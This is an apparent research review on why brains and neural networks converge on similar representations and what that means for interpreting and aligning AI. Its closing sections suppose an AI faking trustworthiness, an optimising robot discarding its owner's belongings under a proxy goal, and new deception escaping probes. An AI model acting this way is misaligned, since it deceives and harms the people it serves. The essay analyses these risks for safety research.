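Researchers have mostly measured the theorem's conclusion (last row) without checking the conditions that would explain it. For example, Chen and Bonner call a dimension universal if other networks' activity can predict it. Such dimensions may be natural latents of the photographed scenes, but the networks could also share them because they had similar training. A failed linear prediction wouldn't refute the theorem, since a more complicated function might have worked.

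The theory seems directly testable. Researchers could show a network one half of a scene at a time, then check whether each half reveals the same value of a given dimension and whether knowing that value removes most of the dependence between the halves. If the theory explains convergence, universal dimensions should do better on both measures than dimensions peculiar to one network or equally strong dimensions from untrained networks.

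### From edges to dogs

Natural latents provide the best argument for inferring shared concepts from shared circuits. The direction of a long, straight border is visible in either half of it, and once the direction is known, surface details at one end are little help in predicting those at the other. Edge orientation is therefore roughly a natural latent of a small part of an image. On a larger scale, a dog's head and its hind legs each indicate what kind of animal it is. Different training objectives produce similar edge filters, which suggests that learners acquire them because of this structure in the images. If so, learners have the same reason to learn such structure at the scale of whole objects, and the dimensions that networks share in their late layers are some evidence that they do.

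However, an early filter can vary in only a few ways. It covers a small patch of an image, and the statistics of natural images, together with some limit on activity, fix most of its properties except angle, width and position. Categories can vary far more. There are 524,287 ways to divide twenty kinds of animal into two groups. Most are useless, but people have reasons to separate animals that are dangerous, edible, nocturnal or protected by law, and these divisions cut across one another. Which divisions a system learns depends on its task. Two systems could detect the same edges in a picture and still group the animals in it differently, just as insects with the same smell circuit could group odours differently.

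Some concepts depend so heavily on goals that examining the object won't reveal them. A gardener and a botanist can look at the same plant, identify its species and predict its growth equally well, but only the gardener needs to know whether it is a weed, which can't be determined from the plant alone. A defender of natural abstractions could reply that "weed" is a natural latent of gardens and gardeners together, because it can be inferred from what several gardeners pull up. The botanist would also learn the concept after a few examples.

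That reply relies on a distinction Jenner and colleagues draw between the abstractions a system uses now and those it could learn. Someone who has never seen snow has no concept of it but would learn it quickly. The hypothesis is more plausible as a claim about what general learners can learn, but that version is harder to test by comparing circuits, because two systems that could both learn a concept may not share any circuits for it now.

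## Physical constraints, environment statistics and human data as causes of convergence

People and current networks share some concepts, and whether a new kind of AI system would learn them too depends on why. If brains and networks match because both have to limit their activity, a system without that constraint may not match them. But if they match because the world contains edges and animals, any capable system that observes it will probably learn the same concepts.

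The main candidate causes of convergence are physical limits (on energy, wiring and noise), the statistics of the environment, the task, the architecture, and data and labels that people produced. Only some of these would affect an AI system unlike a brain. A neuron uses energy whenever it fires, but a computer chip usually does the same multiplications whether a unit is active or silent. Long nerve fibres take up space in the skull, while in software a connection takes the same resources whichever two units it joins. An AI system therefore has these limits only if its designers add them, although every system has a finite number of units and training examples, and those limits may have similar effects. The statistics of the environment should affect any system that observes the same things at a similar scale. Human data should make systems alike only while people supply it.

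To find out which candidates matter, researchers can change one at a time.

### Wiring costs

Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues (2023) did this for wiring in *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings*. They gave each of a network's 100 units a fixed position in a three-dimensional box. The network saw a goal and then had to choose which of two steps led towards it. Training minimised

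task error + γ Σ |wᵢⱼ| dᵢⱼ cᵢⱼ,

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between two units, dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, cᵢⱼ measures how easily signals travel between them through the whole network, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Comparison networks paid for large weights but not for distance.

The MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023) describes the system as a very simplified version of the brain. The spatial networks developed modules, or groups of densely connected units, with short routes between them. Units with similar functions ended up close together, and many units responded to a mixture of task variables. All these features also occur in primate cortex.

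Some of this follows almost directly from the penalty. If long connections are penalised, a network does better when units that need to exchange signals are close together. The more informative result is that one penalty produced several features together that neuroscientists had often studied separately. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) adds that penalising long connections favours a particular kind of modular network, whose weights are far from randomly arranged.

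Real brains don't simply minimise wiring. *Spatial Embedding Imposes Constraints on the Network Architectures of Neural Systems* (2018) cites a finding that rearranging the neurons of the worm *C. elegans* could reduce its wiring by 48 per cent. Models that limit wiring and favour efficient communication resemble real brain networks more closely than models that only limit wiring.

*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* describes networks whose units represented brain regions. Only the networks with a spatial layout predicted recorded fMRI activity, and the prediction depended on the regions being in their true positions. This part of the match between network and brain comes from the brain's shape, so we should not expect it in a system with a different shape or no spatial layout.

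### Energy and prediction

According to predictive coding theory, the brain continually predicts its sensory input and suppresses whatever it predicted correctly, leaving mainly prediction errors. Modellers usually build this mechanism in by hand. *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks* (Ali, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an energy penalty would produce it.

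Their network had 784 units, each driven by one pixel of an image. It saw handwritten digits in numerical order, starting anywhere and returning to zero after nine. The total input to the units at time t was

aₜ = W hₜ₋₁ + xₜ,

where xₜ is the image, hₜ₋₁ is the units' previous output and W is the table of connections between them. Training adjusted only W, to make the average size of aₜ as small as possible. The network could not learn to ignore the image, because the connections from the pixels were fixed. It could only cancel the image, by making W hₜ₋₁ as close as possible to −xₜ, and to do that it had to know which digit was coming.

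Ali and colleagues acknowledge that minimising the network's energy use is almost the same as predicting the input. Prediction was therefore nearly built into the training objective, but the units also developed a division of labour that was not built in. Some units signalled unexpected input, and about 17 others, mostly at the dark edges of the picture, carried predictions. When the researchers disabled the prediction units, the network's energy use no longer fell as the sequence went on. Disabling the same number of other units made little difference. They found the same pattern with small colour photographs, though with fewer than two prediction units per network on average.

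The result also depends on what counts as energy. When Ali and colleagues penalised only the units' output, strong, imprecise inhibition silenced the networks, and they didn't form sharp predictions. This dependence is a reason for caution, as was the dependence of grid cells on the choice of training targets. But penalising total input is easier to justify, because transmitting signals across synapses uses a large share of the cortex's energy.

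Others have since extended the approach. Nortmann, Sulewski and Kietzmann (2025), in *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency*, gave a network a series of glimpses of a scene, along with signals about its next eye movement. Trained with only an energy penalty, the network learned to predict and suppress what it would see next, and to convert positions relative to the eye into positions in the image. Zhang, Chitic and Bohté (2025), in *Energy optimization induces predictive-coding properties in a multi-compartment spiking neural network model*, found similar properties in a network whose units fire separate spikes, as neurons do.

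An energy limit can lead a network to predict its inputs only if those inputs are predictable. If the digits had come in random order, the network would have had nothing to learn about which one came next, even with the same energy penalty. *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System* makes the more general point that a code efficient for one set of input statistics is inefficient for others. Two systems with identical energy limits could therefore develop different codes in different environments.

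### Non-negative activity

Smell and navigation networks both needed a ban on negative values to develop their most brain-like features. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, explain why such a ban can matter. Suppose that two independent factors, e₁ and e₂, each have an average of zero, a variance of σ² and a range from −a to a. A neuron responds to them with activity

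z = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + b.

Since z can't be negative, the baseline b must be at least a(|w₁| + |w₂|). With the lowest baseline allowed, the neuron's average squared activity, which stands for its energy use, is

(σ² + a²)(w₁² + w₂²) + 2a²|w₁||w₂|.

The last term is the extra energy a neuron uses when it mixes factors, and it is zero only if the neuron responds to a single factor. If the factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a neuron with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 uses about 2.29 units of energy, while one with weights of 1 and 0 uses about 1.33.

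The argument assumes that activity is a linear function of the factors. Whittington and colleagues originally published a broader theorem, for networks that receive only mixtures of the factors, without stating this assumption. They have since corrected it and given a counterexample, in which one neuron responds to positive values of a mixture and another to negative values, as the ON and OFF pathways do for changes in brightness. Neither neuron needs a baseline, and in their example this code uses half the energy of the best linear one. It also uses the same energy for every rotation of the two factors, so minimizing energy does not favor separating them.

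For nonlinear networks, the evidence is experimental. Networks with non-negative activity and penalties on activity and weights generally developed units that each represented a single factor, and removing any of these constraints from a simple network left the factors mixed. In deep networks given nonlinear data, only the later layers separated the factors.

The networks' experience also affected which variables they separated. Whittington and colleagues trained a model to track its position and nearby objects. When the objects changed position between environments, the model developed grid cells for position and a separate group of cells for objects. When the objects always stayed in the same places, the grid patterns shifted towards the objects. Similarly, grid cells in rodents had shifted towards rewards in one study but not in another. In the first study, the animals ran fixed routes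 between the rewards, so position and reward did not vary independently.

This suggests that physical limits and the environment explain different parts of a match. The environment determines which factors vary independently, and the limits help determine whether each factor gets its own neurons. An AI system without those limits might still represent position and objects as separate directions, even if none of its units resembled a grid cell. Activations in a language model's residual stream can be negative, so the theory gives no reason to expect single-factor units there.

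Physical limits don't all lead to the same format either. Achterberg's spatial networks saved energy with units that mixed task variables, while Whittington and colleagues' networks separated them. The tasks may explain the difference, since Whittington and colleagues suggest that mixing works well when there are only a few kinds of trial to remember, and that separation helps when a system must handle new combinations.

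### Training images

*A Large-Scale Examination of Inductive Biases* (Conwell et al., 2024) compared 224 image models with brain scans of people looking at photographs, varying one model property at a time. Convolutional networks and transformers predicted the scans about equally well, as did models trained on images alone and models trained to match images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

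This seems to favour data over architecture and task as the cause of convergence. However, many models scored about equally well even though their representations clearly differed, and Conwell and colleagues suspect that the usual mappings from models to brains are too flexible. Mappings that hide differences between representations could also hide an effect of architecture.

Behavioural tests provide evidence, without brain scans, that training images affect whether a classifier relies on shape, as people mostly do, or on texture. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named one of the two, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, chose it 22 per cent of the time. The researchers then trained the same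 architecture, with the same labels, on photographs redrawn in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which made texture a poor guide to the category. It then chose the shape 81 per cent of the time, and the change in images must have been the cause.

*Adopting a Human Developmental Visual Diet Yields Robust, Shape-Based AI Vision* (Lu et al., 2025) tested a training method closer to human experience than training on repainted photographs. Newborns see blurry images with little contrast and weak colour, so Lu and colleagues degraded the training images in the same way and gradually improved them, following measurements of how children's vision matures. The resulting models relied on shape more than any previously reported and coped better with distorted images.

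Both experiments show that a systematic difference between networks and people can come from differences in what they see. They don't settle whether networks need human-like experience to overcome it. Geirhos and colleagues found in 2021 that models trained on much larger collections of images also made choices closer to people's, although their training didn't imitate infancy. A proponent of the Platonic hypothesis would expect this, because on that view the texture preference is a mistake that enough data corrects.

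### The Umwelt representation hypothesis

Bosch and colleagues think such differences are usually specialisations and not mistakes. They take the word *Umwelt* from the biologist Jakob von Uexküll, who used it for the part of the world that an animal can sense and that matters to it. A bee's Umwelt includes the ultraviolet patterns on flowers but excludes red. They hypothesise that a system's representations depend on its Umwelt, which depends on its surroundings, senses, body, goals and resources. A network also has an Umwelt, determined by its architecture, training data and objective.

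No system can improve everything at once. Processing the whole visual field as sharply as the centre of our gaze would take a brain about ten times as large, and the extra detail could slow the response to an approaching predator. Each system therefore compromises, and two systems match to the extent that their constraints overlap. The hypothesis predicts partial alignment, in which some systems share some of their representations. Two people might agree on what counts as a face but differ in how they represent particular faces, while a fly would share less with either.

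Bosch and colleagues argue that the differences between systems are too orderly to be error, which is how the rival view, the extended Anna Karenina scenario, treats whatever systems don't share. The Bogong moth has visual neurons that serve as a star compass, and mantis shrimps have up to sixteen types of photoreceptor, while people have three. People also differ from one another. Learning to read produces a region of visual cortex that responds to words, and long childhood experience with Pokémon seems to produce one that responds to the characters.

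These examples don't all count equally against the Platonic hypothesis. A mantis shrimp and a person receive different information, and Huh and colleagues already accept that systems can align only as far as their inputs share information. Readers and Pokémon players have had different training. Differences between systems that receive the same information are a better test, such as the texture preference when a person and a classifier look at the same picture. Bosch and colleagues also cite differences between networks that vary only in their random starting weights, but these fit their own hypothesis poorly. Such networks have the same data, design and goal, so none is adapted to anything that the others are not.

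Their most serious charge is that the studies have found one cluster of systems with a human-like Umwelt and mistaken it for a universal pattern. People take the training photographs, name the categories and choose objectives that suit human purposes, and they often borrow architectural ideas from the human brain. The brain recordings mostly come from people looking at still pictures while keeping their eyes fixed. Smell offers some evidence that other clusters exist, since mosquitoes combine receptors that flies and mice keep separate.

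### Shared structure beneath the overlap

A universalist can ask why such different systems have overlapping constraints. Light-sensitive cells evolved several times in separate lineages, and an animal can detect a solid obstacle by sight, touch, whiskers or echo, which share almost nothing except the obstacle. The overlap between Umwelts may therefore come from the structure of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis would predict.

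Bosch and colleagues accept that some features, perhaps including solid obstacles, may be common to all animals. But they argue that a structure shared by several Umwelts need not be part of a single best representation of the world, because it may be useful only where those Umwelts overlap. They also doubt that greater capacity would remove the differences. A bee with a larger brain and more data would still have a bee's body and needs, so it would not acquire human representations. They allow that an enormous model might combine every Umwelt, but expect it to need some way of selecting what matters in a given situation, so that only parts of it would resemble any one animal.

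This answer works better against the Platonic hypothesis than against Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. A model that combined every Umwelt would contain the human summaries along with many others, and Wentworth's hypothesis allows a learner to have other concepts. Both sides agree that a useful representation leaves out most of the detail, but they disagree about what determines which details it keeps. Wentworth argues that physical processes erase most details before they reach any distant observer, whatever that observer wants, while Bosch and colleagues argue that much of the selection depends on the observer's needs. Both could be true of the same concept, since physics might limit the summaries worth having to a few thousand, of which a bee needs some and a person needs others.

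The Umwelt hypothesis, like the efficient-coding explanation of the mosquito's mixed receptors, can fit almost any result, because any two systems share some constraints and differ in others. Testing it requires measuring how much their constraints overlap before comparing their representations.

### Causes shared in the seven cases

The table lists what the compared systems had in common, or what researchers gave them in common, apart from the match itself.

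| Systems compared | Physical limits | Environment | Task | Architecture or descent | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion circuits in flies and mice | Properties of neurons | Moving edges | Detecting direction | Some inherited genes | None |
| Smell circuits in animals and networks | Positive weights, or noise and a fixed receptor budget | Mixtures of odorants, simulated for the networks | Telling smells apart | Layers modelled on the fly's | Smell categories in one study |
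| Grid cells in mammals and networks | Non-negative activity | Flat, open floors | Tracking position | Recurrent connections, and targets modelled on place cells | None |
| Edge and texture-boundary detectors in networks and visual cortex | Some limit on activity or weights | Natural scenes | Little overlap | Tolerance to shifts, borrowed from the cortex | Photographs and labels, for the networks |
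| Dimensions in vision networks and primate cortex | Unclear | Scenes with objects | Often recognising objects | Processing in successive layers | Photographs, in training and in tests |
| Image models and text models | Limited size | The scenes behind pictures and captions | Little overlap | Often transformers | Pictures, captions and other text |
| Language models and human brains | Limited capacity, perhaps | The world that people write about | Processing language | Little overlap | Nearly all the model's training text |

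Only the environment column has a clear entry in every row, which is some evidence that the environment matters. It is also the hardest cause to remove, because two systems whose environments shared nothing would have little in common to represent.

The flies and mice in the first row learned nothing from people, but they could match because both have brains made of neurons. That explanation doesn't apply to the language models in the last row, though learning from human writing could have given them human concepts directly. The smell and navigation networks largely avoid both problems, but their match depended on constraints that researchers chose. So no case yet combines different physical parts, data that people didn't select and settings that researchers chose without knowing the answer.

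### A test that separates the accounts

Researchers could build such a case by training networks on video from the viewpoints of several species. One set of networks might learn from a camera worn by a person, another from a camera worn by a cat, and a third from a bee-sized drone that also detects ultraviolet. Each network would learn to predict what comes next in its video and to find what its animal looks for. Half the networks in each set would have penalties on energy and wiring.

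The researchers would then film new scenes with all three cameras at once and ask how similarly the networks represent them. They would score only properties that every camera can detect, such as the positions of solid objects, since nobody expects agreement about what one system can't see. Let A be the average agreement between networks with the same Umwelt but different random starts, and B the average agreement between networks with different Umwelts. The important quantity is the gap,

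G = A − B,

and how it changes as the networks grow and receive more video.

If the Platonic hypothesis is right, G should shrink towards zero as models improve, because better models approach the same representation whatever their purposes. If the Umwelt hypothesis is right, G should stay well above zero however large the networks get, and the bee networks should match recordings from bees better than the human networks do. If physical limits are the main cause of the networks' resemblance to brains, the networks with penalties should match brain recordings better than those without, in all three sets. If human data is the main cause, the cat and bee networks should match human brains much less well than the human networks do, even on properties that all the networks can detect.

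The natural abstraction hypothesis is harder to test this way, because a cat network might contain the human summaries but give them little weight. The researchers would therefore have to check both whether the networks treat the same scenes as similar and whether each network's activity contains the variables that the others rely on. They would also have to agree beforehand on how large a remaining gap would count against convergence. Otherwise, both sides could claim success if the gap shrank by half and then leveled off.

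## What convergence would mean for predicting, interpreting and aligning AI systems

A rough, partial match between a new AI system and earlier ones is enough for people who want to know what the new system has learned. But giving a system a goal requires a match that holds in situations nobody has seen, and there is much less evidence for that.

### Predicting the concepts of a new model

The closest thing to a successful prediction is the high-low frequency detector. Olah and colleagues proposed it as a universal feature, and Ding and colleagues later found partly similar neurons in mice. The success is small because an early visual feature can take few forms, and it is weak evidence about whether anyone could predict a concept such as "door".

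If the last ten image models had a dimension for animals, the eleventh very probably will too, as long as developers keep using similar photographs and methods. Under the natural abstraction hypothesis, researchers could in principle list a model's concepts before training it, even for a new kind of model, by looking for natural latents in the training data. However, Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives only the conditions that such variables must meet, not a practical way to find them in millions of photographs.

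A forecaster also has to choose the right level of description. Predicting that every copy of GPT-2 will somehow detect medical writing would probably be right, but predicting that a particular neuron will appear in another copy would nearly always be wrong, because few of GPT-2's neurons were universal.

A high success rate isn't enough either. Suppose that 95 out of 100 everyday concepts turn up in any competent model. Someone who predicts that all 100 will be present is right 95 per cent of the time without any theory. Informative forecasts are about concepts that one model might have and another lack, and they must include some predictions that a concept is absent.

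### Carrying probes and labels between models

Researchers can spend months working out what the directions in one model mean, and they would like to reuse that work on the next model. Probes and steering vectors, two common tools, depend on such directions. A probe is a simple classifier that detects a concept in a model's activity, and a steering vector is a direction that researchers add to the activity to change the model's behaviour.

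Models differ in their number of units, so researchers first need a map between them. They run models A and B on the same text and fit

h_B ≈ M h_A + b,

where h_A and h_B are the two models' activities, M is a table of weights and b is a constant. If adding δ steers model A, the corresponding change in B is

[M(h_A + δ) + b] − [M h_A + b] = Mδ,

so Mδ should steer model B. The same map carries probes in the opposite direction. A probe that computes w·h_B in model B becomes w·(M h_A + b), which researchers can calculate from A's activity alone.

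*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fits this map on neutral text without concept labels, so the map has no information about which directions matter. If a transferred vector still works, both models must encode the concept along directions that the map matches up. This doesn't show that the two representations are identical, as the paper notes.

*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) tested steering vectors transferred between two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The vectors were meant to make a model answer in another European language, although no prompt explicitly asked for one. After transfer, they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. The paper's scores for how much a vector lost in transfer clustered around 0 and 1, so an average would describe hardly any of the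 languages.

In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), researchers steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using vectors from the 1-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions. The transferred vectors usually had similar effects to the originals. The method relies on the unembeddings, the vectors that turn a model's final activity into a score for each token, and requires them to have a similar geometric orientation in both models.

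A failed transfer is weak evidence that the second model lacks the concept, because the map between the models may be poor. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) reports two ways of steering a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model with a smaller model's vectors. Mapping the smaller model's activity directly was less effective than first describing it as a combination of sparse-autoencoder features and then mapping those. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes a method that lets several layers of one model correspond to several layers of the other. It steered better than every alternative the researchers tried, in some cases by a large margin.

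The successes are also weak evidence for convergence, because many of these models are related. Google trained both Gemma models to imitate a larger model's predictions, and Meta made its small Llamas by pruning an 8-billion-parameter one. This hardly matters in practice, since a company that wants to reuse its labels on its next model is usually working with related models too. But some information barely transfers. For example, Usama and Chang's probe for whether a model would solve a problem did little better than guessing on a different model.

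A more serious limitation for safety is that a map from an old model can't carry over a concept the old model didn't have. If the new model has learned something unfamiliar, researchers will find all their old labels in it and may think the list is complete. A probe for deception could detect simple lies accurately in the new model but miss a kind of deception that only the new model is capable of. Researchers could look for unfamiliar concepts in the part of the new model's activity that the map leaves unexplained, h_B − (M h_A + b). Noise and nonlinear relationships would also leave a remainder, but a structured one would be worth investigating.

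Interpretation therefore needs only modest convergence between models. Their units and distances can differ, as long as some adjustment makes their features correspond on inputs that people can check.

### Teaching image models the human hierarchy

Even if a model has a human concept, the concept may have too little influence on what the model treats as similar. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) found this with the odd-one-out task. They collected judgements from 473 people on three kinds of image trio: those drawn from broadly different categories, those drawn from within one category, and those that tested where one category ends and another begins.

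Most models did well at the boundaries between categories, and the best agreed with people's majority choice 94 per cent of the time. On the broad categories, the models agreed with the majority only 36 to 57 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 33 per cent. One standard classifier placed lizards near some plants and fruits because they had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Two versions of Gemini, which also process language, did about as well as the better image models or slightly better, so adding language had not solved the problem.

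The researchers then used 4.7 million odd-one-out choices made by 12,340 people to train the human structure into SigLIP, a model that had learned from images and captions. They fitted an affine map to SigLIP's representations, the same kind of adjustment that researchers use to transfer steering vectors. The map could stretch, shrink and mix the existing dimensions but couldn't add information about a picture. SigLIP's agreement with people rose from 44 to 62 per cent. Because the human choices are noisy, even a perfect model would reach only about 67 per cent.

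The adjusted SigLIP then judged ten million trios of photographs, and the researchers fine-tuned other models to reproduce its judgements. These models agreed with people on 66 to 69 per cent of the trios from broad categories, compared with 62 per cent for individual people. The models scored higher because the test counts agreement with the majority, and individuals often differ from it. According to the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), this fine-tuning takes several orders of magnitude less computation than training from scratch.

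The need for correction counts against the Platonic hypothesis more than against the natural abstraction hypothesis. The Platonic hypothesis is about which things a model treats as similar, and before the correction the models differed both from people and from one another. The natural abstraction hypothesis requires only that the models contain the right variables. The affine map closed more than three-quarters of the gap between SigLIP's score and the best possible score, so SigLIP already contained most of what people use in these judgements. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that an image network had dimensions for kinds of object but gave them less weight than people do.

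But the ease of the correction isn't strong evidence for natural abstractions, because SigLIP could have learned the human categories from its captions. The models also became more alike after fine-tuning, but learning from the same teacher would have that effect anyway. After the correction, the models were better at learning a category from a single example in 32 of 40 comparisons. This suggests that the human hierarchy is useful, although people had also defined the categories in those tests.

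Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that perfect agreement with people may not always be desirable, because human judgements contain mistakes and may vary between individuals and cultures. This is a much larger problem for moral concepts.

### Alignment by default

In *Alignment By Default* (2020), Wentworth considers whether an AI system might acquire a usable concept of human values just by learning to predict the world. He imagines simulating every molecule in a group of people. The simulation could predict anything they did, so in one sense it would contain their values, but no identifiable part of it would stand for them. Similarly, a molecular simulation of a forest would have no part that stood for "tree", yet real networks often have a single unit or direction for trees. Wentworth thinks this is because networks can't track every molecule and have to rely on natural abstractions. If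 human values are among these abstractions, a network trained only for prediction should represent them in a form simple enough to find.

Wentworth estimated about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for predictive power, including neural networks, would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. The estimate did not cover whether such systems would act on those values. He later described the figure more narrowly, as the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions, and raised it to at least 85 per cent. He was less certain about values themselves. A system could have good concepts of pain and freedom without a simple variable for how people would trade one against the other.

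When developers train such a system on data about what people want, the data are only a proxy for human values. For example, raters may approve of some answers that merely look good, and a system that modelled the rating process exactly could exploit this. But on this argument, if the data are noisy, the system's existing concept of human values may fit them about as well as an exact model of the rating process, and be easier to use.

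For this to work, the data must be good enough to pick out the right concept but too noisy to reveal the rating process. Wentworth acknowledges that such data may not exist. A more capable system would presumably need less data to work out the rating process, so the conditions may become harder to meet as systems improve. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance, assuming that the system already had the concept. Multiplying by the 70 per cent chance that it does gives 7 to 14 per cent, consistent with his overall estimate of about 10 per cent. He suggested perhaps half that for the long term.

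### From having a concept to acting on it

The estimate is low mainly because a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. A con artist understands his victims' hopes well, and an AI system with other goals could use its concept of human values to appear trustworthy. A concept can also affect one part of a model's behaviour but not another. When researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside Claude, it named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish.

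In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes that researchers find a model's internal concept of a suitable goal and the process by which it searches for plans, then rewire that process to pursue the goal. This assumes that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the model contains a general search process that can work towards different goals. The rewiring would eliminate the risk that training produces a different goal from the intended one, but people would still have to choose the right goal. Wentworth guesses that a model's internal language can express "what the user intends" more easily than "human values".

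Several readers doubted that capable systems would contain such a search process. One cited the chess program Stockfish, which relies heavily on specialised shortcuts for judging whether a move is likely to win. If it had to collect as many pawns as possible instead, those shortcuts would no longer help. Wentworth had argued that general methods can produce shortcuts for new goals. In a maze, for instance, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit as a rough guide, wherever the exit is. Another reader accepted that a redirected system might be less efficient but thought it could be good enough, provided it faced little competition from unmodified systems.

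Even complete convergence of concepts wouldn't settle this dispute, because it is about how a system chooses its actions.

### Agreement that fails under optimisation

A system might still cause harm even if the concept motivating it matches the human one in nearly every ordinary case. Wentworth cites Goodhart's law here, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once someone tries to maximise it.

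Suppose a household robot is choosing a plan for tidying a room. Its owner considers the room tidy if she can find her things, while the robot considers it tidy if few things are lying about. For 99.9 per cent of plans, the owner and the robot give the same score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. In the remaining 0.1 per cent, the robot throws her things away. She scores these plans 0, but the robot scores them 101.

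Someone who tested the robot's concept on randomly chosen plans would find one disagreement in a thousand. But the robot considers n plans and chooses the one with the highest score, so it makes a terrible choice if even one of them involves throwing her things away. The probability of this is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The owner's average score is 0.999ⁿ × 100n/(n + 1), since the best of n ordinary plans scores 100n/(n + 1) on average.

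| Plans considered | Chance that the robot throws her things away | Owner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 10 | 1% | 90 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 90 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 37 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 0 |

Searching through more plans helps at first and then makes things much worse, even though the robot's concept stays the same. The harm depends on which plans they disagree about. If the robot gave the bad plans random scores between 0 and 100, its chance of choosing a bad plan would stay at 0.1 per cent no matter how many plans it considered.

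Researchers searched for images that produced a chosen response in an image network, and found metamers that people couldn't recognise. This shows that a search can find inputs on which networks and people disagree, but not how often a system with an everyday goal would come across them. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem doesn't rule out such inputs, because its errors are averages over the situations that both agents expect, and an optimiser can make a rare situation common.

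One possible remedy is to limit the search. In the example, the owner does best when the robot considers about thirty plans, but she would need to know how common the bad plans are to work out that number. Another is to improve the robot's concept. If bad plans were ten times rarer, the robot could consider about ten times as many at the same risk, so a closer match would help but would not make unlimited search safe. Wentworth himself doesn't think redirecting a system's search is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, and he would prefer a goal for which small errors have mild consequences.

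### Whether values are as natural as trees

Human values may also be harder to summarise than trees, because evolution assembled them from many separate impulses that happened to help our ancestors reproduce. Wentworth replies that trees are just as haphazard inside, yet "tree" is still a natural abstraction because it summarises what one tree has in common with distant ones. He expects people to have values in roughly the way trees have branching patterns.

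He takes the differences between distant cultures more seriously as an objection to this view. A defender could answer that people from different cultures can usually understand what they disagree about. They may share a concept of freedom, for example, even if some value it more than others do. This supports the claim that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but not the claim that there is one natural way to rank them.

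Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, objects that human values depend partly on the mind that has them. For instance, whether something is easy to understand depends on what the observer finds difficult, and an AI system might have no equivalent of effort. One reader replied that a system would need such concepts anyway to predict people, just as it is easier to predict students' mistakes in a mathematics problem if you know the right answer. That is a good reason to expect the system to have these concepts, but they would be part of its model of people, so the problem of motivating the system to act on them would remain.

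### Alien concepts

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that AI doesn't think with the concepts people use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth identifies this as their main disagreement and describes what would follow if Yudkowsky were right. If a powerful system could not contain a faithful translation of human concepts, it couldn't reliably follow instructions, because it couldn't represent what the words mean to us. A system that wanted to keep humans around might replace us with something that fits its own concept of "human" but not ours. Interpretability would provide only rough correlations. Wentworth says he would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable in such a world, but he thinks there is only about a 10 to 20 per cent chance that Yudkowsky is basically right on this point.

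Yudkowsky took a more moderate position in his reply beneath the essay than in his earlier statement. He expects some overlap in concepts used to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects less overlap in concepts about possible actions, and much less in concepts that depend on the system's own internals. He also doubts that current methods can reliably direct a system towards any intended goal, even if the system has an adequate concept of it. Wentworth agrees about training, and mostly places his hopes in other methods, such as redirecting a system's search.

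Evidence from current networks mostly concerns predictive concepts, on which Wentworth and Yudkowsky already partly agree. Edges, kinds of animal and the binding sites of proteins are all features of the world outside the system. Grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts, which provides some evidence about concepts used to choose actions. Wentworth expects people to remain able to learn unfamiliar AI concepts, at least until systems run on hardware so large that some of their concepts wouldn't fit in a human brain. To test Yudkowsky's narrower claim, researchers could check whether people and models agree most in how they represent objects, less in how they represent possible actions, and least in how they represent their own abilities.
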